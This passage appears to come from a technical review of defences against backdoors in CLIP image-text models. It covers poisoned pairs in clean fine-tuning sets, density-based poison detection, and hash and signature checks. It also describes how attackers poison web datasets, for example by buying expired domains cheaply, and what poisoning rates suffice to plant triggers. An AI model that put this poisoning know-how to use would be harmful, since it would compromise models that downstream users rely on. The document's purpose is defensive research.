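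The test could then add 0, 12, 25 or 50 poisoned pairs, the last three being about 0.005%, 0.01% and 0.02% of the set. Repeating it with 100,000 pairs and the same number of updates would show whether the damage depends on the number of leftover pairs or on their share of the set. Carlini and Terzis found that the number matters more when an attacker poisons pretraining data, but nobody has checked this for cleaning. Each condition would need several runs and several learning rates, because a rate that suits a pure set may not suit an impure one.

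### What studies of image classifiers add

Later work on CLIP has mostly not tested clean sets that contain poisoned pairs. Kong and colleagues, for example, used only clean images in their main experiments. Wei and colleagues, who studied classifiers, assumed that the clean images were selected perfectly, so they did not test selection mistakes either.

An older classifier study, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), did leave poisoned images in the clean set. It used 1,000 images of traffic signs to test two methods of repairing a model that had learned a patch backdoor from 5% poisoned data. Both methods estimate the trigger, stamp it on some of the clean images and train the model to label those images correctly.

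| Method | ASR before repair | ASR with 1,000 clean images | ASR with some poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 97.4 | 18.8 | 62.7 (30 poisoned) |
| I-BAU | 97.4 | 12.6 | 81.8 (8 poisoned) |

Eight poisoned images in a thousand undid most of I-BAU's repair. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how many images each one stamps with a trigger. I-BAU stamps fewer, so the remaining poisoned images more easily outweigh the stamped images that train the model to ignore the trigger. The same could happen to the CLIP methods that reconstruct a trigger, but their published tests don't include clean sets that contain poisoned pairs.

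The poisoned shares are much higher than in the CLIP tests (0.8% and 3%), but so was the original poisoning rate. The poisoned share in I-BAU's clean set was about one-sixth of that in the training data, which is close to the one-fifth and one-tenth in Verma and colleagues' test. Relative to the original poisoning rate, the classifier results look less reassuring than the raw percentages suggest.

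Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out clean images by eye. Participants were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, but missed some. They did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the image and kept the correct label, as in a label-consistent attack.

Some evidence suggests, however, that a large, nearly clean set can be better than a small pure one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compared classifier defences that had 5% guaranteed clean data with the same defences using a clean subset split automatically from the poisoned training set. The number of successful defences rose from 23 with the guaranteed clean data to 25 when the split used a tenth of the training set, and to 35 when it used all of it. An automatic split may well leave some poison behind, but the gain could still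 come entirely from the extra images, since the comparison changes both size and purity.

### How size affects the chance of a pure set

A user who draws pairs at random from a web dataset can estimate how many poisoned ones to expect. If a share $p$ of the source is poisoned and the user draws $n$ pairs, the expected number of poisoned pairs is $np$, and the chance of drawing none is

$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

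The table gives the expected number of poisoned pairs in the clean set, then the chance that there are none. Bansal and colleagues backdoored a model trained from scratch even at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0025%.

| Pairs drawn | 0.0025% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.05% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 / 98% | 0.1 / 90% | 0.5 / 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 / 78% | 1 / 37% | 5 / 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 / 8% | 10 / under 0.01% | 50 / practically 0 |
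| 250,000 | 6.25 / 0.2% | 25 / practically 0 | 125 / practically 0 |

At the sizes that CleanCLIP and PAR normally use, an unfiltered set will almost certainly contain some poisoned pairs. If 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, a set of 100,000 has a 97% chance of containing at least five, the number that spoiled cleaning for Verma and colleagues. If 0.0025% are poisoned, the chance is 11%.

Solving the formula for $n$ shows how small a set must be to be pure with 95% confidence:

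$$n\le\frac{-\ln 0.95}{p}\approx\frac{0.051}{p}$$

That gives about 2,000 pairs at a rate of 0.0025%, 500 at 0.01% and 100 at 0.05%. Even 10,000 pairs were too few for CleanCLIP to remove the noise patch, so its users can't solve the problem by drawing fewer pairs. Methods that work with about a thousand images, such as CLIP-Inspector's trigger search, are in a better position.

Drawing fewer pairs doesn't reduce the poisoned share on average. A small set will often contain no poisoned pairs, but when it does contain any, they make up a larger share of it. One poisoned pair among 10,000 is 0.01%, twice the share of five among 100,000. If the share determines the damage, the outcome is less predictable with a small set.

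Filtering the clean set helps far more than shrinking it. A filter that caught 99% of the poisoned pairs would reduce a poisoning rate of 0.01% to about 0.0001%, and a set of 100,000 pairs would then have a 90% chance of containing no poisoned pairs. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, filtering out the most suspicious 1% of a poisoned CC3M was enough to stop a patch attack on a model trained from scratch.

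### When the clean set could contain the same trigger

The calculation assumes that the source of the clean pairs contains the same attacker's trigger. This is plausible when the checkpoint was poisoned through web data and the user draws the clean pairs from the same dataset or one that links to the same websites. Many web datasets are lists of links, so a copy downloaded before the attacker took over an expired domain can be clean even if later copies contain the poison.

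The assumption is much less plausible when someone fine-tuned a good public model on their own poisoned pairs and uploaded the result, because those pairs may never have appeared on the web. A public dataset might still contain an unrelated attacker's poisoned pairs, but these would not reinforce the backdoor the model already has, and a handful of them is unlikely to plant a new one.

Poisoned pairs also tend to be clustered, because an attacker controls particular websites rather than a random sample of the internet. A user who takes pairs only from a few trusted sites could have a much better chance of a pure set than the table suggests. So could a shop that cleans its model with its own product photographs, unless outside sellers supply them.

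## What users of downloaded checkpoints can obtain and check

Most of the evidence on cleaning relies on the assumption that CC3M is clean. Bansal and colleagues made this assumption about the copy they downloaded in January 2022. One group has since looked for signs of an attack in the dataset and found none, but another found an accidental backdoor in it and a public model that had learned that backdoor.

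### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* ranked CC3M's images by how isolated their vectors were in a CLIP model, then inspected the top-ranked images by eye. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which still had the captions of the missing pictures. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake appears 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is within the 0.01% to 0.1% that researchers usually poison when they backdoor CLIP models trained from scratch. Those who fine-tune a public model usually poison 0.3% to 0.5%.

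To see whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that pulls any image towards the cake caption. They ran the search on their own CC3M model and on a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models. OpenCLIP trained its model on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. When the researchers attached the recovered patterns to ImageNet test images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.4% on their own model and 98.9% on OpenCLIP's.

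A search like this can find patterns that fool a model even without a backdoor. As a control, the researchers ran it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The comparison is a little unfair because the cake search started from a real cake picture, while the shark searches started from random values. The researchers also counted the cakes only in CC3M and inferred from the OpenCLIP result that they are in CC12M. Still, the gap in success rates is wide, and hundreds of copies of the same pair are what an attacker would use to plant a backdoor.

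The cake is fairly harmless, but it weakens the case for using CC3M as a clean set. A random draw of 100,000 pairs would contain about 30 cakes, and a draw of 250,000 about 75. These would probably preserve the cake backdoor, because five leftover pairs in 100,000 were enough to spoil cleaning for Verma and colleagues, though they wouldn't help a banana backdoor survive, since its trigger and target are different. Fine-tuning on unfiltered CC3M is therefore a poor way to repair the OpenCLIP model.

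A user can find this problem without a detector by counting repeated captions. The same count would expose a careless attacker, such as one who spreads 1,500 poisoned pairs over 80 caption templates and so uses each caption about 19 times. It would miss an attacker who takes varied captions from the dataset, as Carlini and Terzis did.

### How the density detector works and what it needs

The ranking that exposed the cakes relies on low poisoning rates. A poisoned model places triggered images close together and far from everything else. If 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, a random batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 of them on average. A triggered image in such a batch usually has no other triggered images near it, so its nearest neighbours are ordinary images and captions that are far away.

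The detector compares each image's vector $q$ with the other image and caption vectors in its batch. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$, and $NN_k(q)$ the set of those $k$ neighbours. One of the scores is the simplified local outlier factor:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

The score is near 1 when the space around a vector is about as crowded as the space around its neighbours, and higher when it is emptier. Another score uses the plain distance $d_k(q)$.

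The researchers measured detection as the percentage chance that a poisoned pair scores higher than a clean one, so a score of 50 would be no better than guessing. The poisoning rate was 0.01% for the patch attack on the ResNet-50, 0.07% for the label-consistent attack and 0.1% for the rest.

| Attack | ResNet-50, density ratio | ViT-B/16, density ratio | ViT-B/16, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
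| Black-and-white patch | 99.9 | 96.4 | 98.5 |
| Faint picture overlay (Blended) | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.7 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 99.9 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| Label-consistent patch | 97.1 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.7 | 86.2 | 78.3 |

The low figures for the label-consistent patch on the vision transformer matter less than they seem to, because that model had barely learned the backdoor (its attack success rate was 19.0%). The researchers recommend using a ResNet-50 for detection, regardless of which model you train afterwards.

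Even a figure of 99.9 leaves many false alarms when poison is this rare. The exact value for the patch is 99.86, so on average 0.14% of clean pairs rank as more suspicious than a poisoned pair. That is about 3,200 pairs in a dataset of 2.3 million, so removing the poison means discarding many clean pairs too. The researchers removed the 10% of pairs ranked most suspicious and retrained from scratch. The ASR fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and accuracy hardly changed. The exceptions were a photo filter used as a trigger (9.6%) and the three triggers with different targets (15.0%).

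Someone who is only building a clean set can easily discard 10% of the data. CC3M would still have more than two million pairs, and a user who needs 100,000 could discard half the dataset and take the least suspicious pairs from the rest.

On four Nvidia A100 GPUs, scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detectors. These times exclude training a CLIP model on the suspect data, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four GPUs. The detector needs this model because only a model that has learned the trigger separates triggered images from the rest. The defender needs the data, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate.

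Someone who worries that candidate clean pairs contain a suspect checkpoint's own trigger may be able to skip the training and score the images with that checkpoint's image encoder, which has already learned to set triggered images apart. The researchers didn't test this use. It might work less well on a model poisoned by brief fine-tuning, where the trigger may have moved the image vectors less.

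### What it costs to poison a web dataset

Most large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address can change the image behind it without changing the list. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way. For at most $60 a year, the attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of them. The table gives some of the results.

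| Dataset | Images, millions | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 in total | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| CC12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

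For CC3M, 0.08% is about 2,600 images, more than the 1,500 that Bansal and colleagues used to plant their backdoors. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had already lapsed. To get the download counts, the researchers bought domains, logged who requested the images, and returned an error instead of a picture.

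The attacker can change the images but not the captions, which are part of the published list. To plant a banana backdoor, they would have to buy domains whose images already have captions about bananas, which leaves fewer images to choose from. Carlini and colleagues tested a related attack under this restriction. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model on the result, which misclassified one chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. That attack targets single pictures and has no reusable trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

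They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. Among domains with more than ten CC3M images, they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Bansal and colleagues were therefore probably right that nobody had deliberately poisoned their copy, although this search would miss an attacker who bought many small domains.

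#### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six, including CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M, now publish a SHA-256 hash for every image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to reject any image whose hash doesn't match.

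Strict checking loses a lot of data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original 2018 files. Website owners had resized or re-encoded most of the other online images, which is harmless but changes the hash. Losing two thirds of the data is a serious problem for pretraining but hardly matters for cleaning, because 1.1 million verified pairs are more than four times the largest budget that PAR normally uses. A user who wants clean CC3M pairs should therefore turn the check on. It proves only that the picture is the one the maintainers saw, so it would not remove the birthday cakes.

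Downloading from lists of addresses remains common. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a new corpus whose builders are working through 940.9 million addresses from DataComp, a public list of image-text pairs. Three web datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their attack came without hashes.

*Theia* (2026) uses a smaller collection, Incidents1M, whose maintainers also publish URLs instead of images. Because so many links had died, the researchers wrote a downloader that keeps trying URLs until it has exactly 100,000 intact images. It checks that each file arrived complete, but this can't show whether the file is the original image.

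It is safer for the maintainers to store the images themselves, because an attacker who buys an expired web domain then gains no control over them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image-text dataset stored this way, which its makers can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain. Users have to trust the maintainers, who choose a replacement whenever they remove an image.

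### Which checkpoints come with their data

Most of the cleaning experiments use OpenAI's CLIP models, but OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it trained them on. Google trained SigLIP on an internal dataset. Developers trained many OpenCLIP models on images from public lists of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp and CC12M, so anyone can see which addresses they used. LAION took its lists offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in them, and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

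A user with a public list of the training data can search it for the poisoned pairs. Finding them would be far more useful than having a clean set, because they would reveal both the trigger and the target, and a defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor easily. The checkpoint was trained on the suspect data, so it could again be used to score the pairs. At the speed reported for CC3M, scoring LAION-400M would take roughly 175 GPU-hours.

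A user who opens a model's list of image links today would see different pictures from the ones the model learned from. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in April 2022 and found that, by their measure, 175 million of its 408 million images had changed since its release in November 2021. An attacker could also restore the original pictures once the developer had finished downloading. A user who searches the list and finds no poisoned images therefore can't conclude that the model is clean.

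### Checking pairs by hand

A user without a detector can inspect every pair by hand. Checking $n$ pairs at $s$ seconds each takes $ns/3600$ hours. A person needs at least about five seconds to look at a picture and read its caption, and thirty seconds would allow some care.

| Clean set | Pairs or images | Hours at 5 seconds each | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning for 37 pet breeds | 592 | 0.8 | 5 |
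| Prompt tuning for ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 16,000 | 22 | 133 |
| CleanCLIP's usual set | 100,000 | 139 | 833 |
| PAR's usual set | 250,000 | 347 | 2,083 |

One person working 40 hours a week would need about three and a half weeks for 100,000 pairs at the faster pace and 21 weeks at the slower one. This is feasible for a company but unrealistic for a student or hobbyist. The few hundred images for a small prompt-tuning job take an afternoon at most.

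Inspection also catches only some kinds of poison. Bansal and colleagues note that people can easily spot attacks that change the caption, for example by labeling a picture of a dog "a photo of a banana". But web captions are often wrong even without an attack, so a reviewer would have to discard many harmless pairs too. A label-consistent attack leaves the caption correct, and people in the study by Zeng and colleagues did little better than chance at spotting such attacks. If 0.05% of the source is poisoned, a set of 100,000 pairs would contain about 50 poisoned ones, and reviewers would have to catch more than 45 of them to leave fewer than five.

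### Who already has a clean set

Bansal and colleagues assume that victims can fine-tune on data from their own application, which is reasonable for many organisations. A shop has product photographs with descriptions, a museum has a catalogue, and a news agency has decades of captioned pictures. Poisoning a web dataset does not give an attacker access to a private archive. These organisations can also pay staff to check a sample.

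Firms' own data is a worse fit than CC3M. In every experiment, cleaning with image-caption pairs from another source lost more accuracy than cleaning with CC3M, and no experiment used a narrow archive such as one shop's catalogue. Many firms also have far fewer than 100,000 captioned images. A firm that needs only a fixed classifier can use a few labelled images per class, but one that wants to keep open-ended search needs captions.

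People without an archive can still get trusted pairs cheaply. The 1.1 million CC3M images that passed the hash check in 2023 are public, and *Theia* shows that a small pipeline can now gather 100,000 images and have a model caption them. Generated pairs, which Singh and colleagues tested, are also cheap, but they lower the model's accuracy on ImageNet, and the user has to trust the generator.

Finding clean pairs is therefore easier than it looks, at least for anyone with some technical skill and a few GPUs. Using them well is harder, because the user can't see how they affect the backdoor.

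### Cleaning without seeing the backdoor

The researchers know the trigger, so they can measure the ASR after every epoch and keep the best model. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Verma and colleagues conclude from their epoch-by-epoch runs that a user can fine-tune a model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone for as long as resources allow and keep the last version. Models pretrained with both the contrastive and self-matching losses were at their best partway through fine-tuning, and the user can't tell when to stop.

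The advice for contrastive-only models comes from small ResNet-50s that Verma and colleagues trained from scratch, and it doesn't suit the stronger public models. When Singh and colleagues doubled the epochs of CleanCLIP on an OpenAI model, they removed more of the backdoor, but the model lost another 3 points of accuracy. A user who keeps training will lose more accuracy and won't know when to stop.

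#### Settings tuned on a known backdoor

Researchers knew the trigger when they chose the published settings that users might adopt. Singh and colleagues tuned PAR, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP on one backdoor, the striped patch in a ResNet-50, and then used the same settings for other triggers and mostly for other models. Verma and colleagues also picked their best models by ASR.

A user can imitate this by planting a known backdoor in a spare copy of the checkpoint, adjusting the settings until cleaning removes it, and then applying those settings to the real one. In Singh and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50, the striped patch was the hardest trigger for PAR, so settings that worked on it would have worked on the others.

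The rehearsal is less reliable on ViT-B/32. With CleanCLIP, the triangle overlay was harder to remove than the striped patch. With PAR, the triangle overlay's ASR was only about 16% in ImageNet classification, but when the model matched COCO photographs with captions, the target was still among the top five captions for 91.5% of triggered images. Raising PAR's threshold from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered this only to 89.2%. A user should therefore rehearse with several kinds of trigger and measure the ASR on the task the model will do. Even then, a real attacker may have used something that the rehearsals didn't cover.

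#### Cleaning a model that had no backdoor

Users also don't know whether a downloaded checkpoint has a backdoor. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to OpenAI's unpoisoned ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy fell by about five points, and the share of COCO photographs with a correct caption in the top five fell from 72.8% to 70.0%. These losses are about as large as those on poisoned models, so users can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the model had a backdoor.

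Most downloaded checkpoints are probably innocent, which makes routine cleaning hard to justify. Let $p$ be the probability that the checkpoint has a backdoor someone will use, $r$ the share of it that cleaning removes, $H$ the harm it would do and $C$ the cost of the lost accuracy. Cleaning is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,H > C$$

For a photo-sorting app, $H$ is too small to justify a guaranteed loss of five points. That loss may be acceptable for a system that screens uploads for banned content, because an attacker has a strong motive to target it. Cleaning is easier to justify when the method does less damage to unpoisoned models. An unpoisoned model lost only about 0.6 points with InverTune, which estimates the trigger before it changes anything.

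### Checking where a checkpoint came from

For some users, the simplest defence needs no clean data. If a file is presented as OpenAI's CLIP, the user can compare its SHA-256 hash with the one OpenAI published. OpenAI's Python package does this automatically when it downloads the weights. The reference hash has to come from the original developer, since a dishonest uploader can publish a matching hash for a doctored file.

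A developer can also digitally sign the hash with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that the file hasn't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because converting a model to another file format or to lower numerical precision also changes its hash. If the hashes don't match, the user can load both versions and compare their vectors for a few hundred images, or download the original.

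This check makes much of the experimental evidence on cleaning less relevant to users. In most of the studies above, researchers poisoned an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it and then cleaned it, and the result was typically several points less accurate than the original. A user could instead download the unpoisoned model from OpenAI and lose no accuracy. In this case, cleaning makes sense only if the re-uploaded version has something the original lacks, such as better performance on medical images. A signature helps little with such a model, because it identifies an uploader the user has no particular reason to trust.

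Hashes and signatures also can't reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining data. The developer would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and every check would pass. OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 with the birthday cake, for example, is a genuine file from a trustworthy source. Such a model has no earlier clean version, so the user depends on fine-tuning. Researchers have tested this case least. Bansal and colleagues and Verma and colleagues cleaned models trained from scratch on poisoned data, but those models had seen at most 6 million image-text pairs and classified at most about a quarter of ImageNet correctly.
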